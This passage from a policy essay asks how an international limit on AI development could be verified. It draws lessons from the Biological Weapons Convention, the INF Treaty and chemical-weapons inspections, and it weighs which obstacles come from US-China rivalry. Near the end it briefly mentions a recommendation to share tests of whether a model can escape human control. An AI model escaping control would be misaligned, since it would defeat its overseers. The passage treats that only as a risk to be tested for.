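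The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

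Large data centres are like missiles in that they are hard to hide and inspectors can count them. AI research is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment. An agreement on chips could therefore borrow much from the INF Treaty, but a ban on research would face the difficulties of the Biological Weapons Convention, even with inspectors.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. A limit on AI development would be harder to verify, because the same data centre could be running a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Negotiators could partly solve this by requiring countries to register every large cluster, so that any unregistered one would be a violation.

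The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty despite their unequal positions. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither risked its security by giving up the missiles. A government that believes superintelligence will decide everything would have nothing comparable to rely on if it accepted a limit on AI. The treaty also shows how an agreement between two powers can break down. Washington withdrew in 2019 because Russia had deployed a banned missile, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked.

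Even if governments have a right to inspect, they may not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member country, but Scher notes that no government has ever asked for one. Cooperation on verification methods may be easier to start. MacCarthy writes in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War.

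### Which obstacles come from rivalry?

One way to separate them is to imagine the same agreement between the United States and Britain. Britain is much further behind in AI than China, but it doesn't treat American leadership as a threat to its survival. The dispute over second place would mostly disappear, and so would the need to threaten anyone's supplies. British inspectors would worry American companies less, and neither government would expect the other to run a secret programme or use a pause to prepare for faster development. These obstacles come from rivalry, and they are the main reason Gan's countries need such intensive monitoring.

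Even if the United States and China were friendly, a joint limit would face other obstacles. The two governments would have to choose what to limit and adjust the limit as algorithms improved. They would have to catch companies and individuals who broke the rules, including some with only a few chips. They could not recall published model weights, and other countries could still attract developers. Voters and companies would still argue about the cost. The two governments might also disagree about how dangerous AI is, as allies often do about other risks.

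Rivalry makes several of these obstacles worse. For example, Britain could rely on American courts to punish an American company that hid a data centre, whereas China would want to see the evidence for itself. Governments can work on better tests and inspection tools now, because these would be useful whether or not relations improve. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two countries share some of their methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Sharing these methods would not slow either country down, but negotiators could hardly agree on which models to limit without tests that both countries accept.
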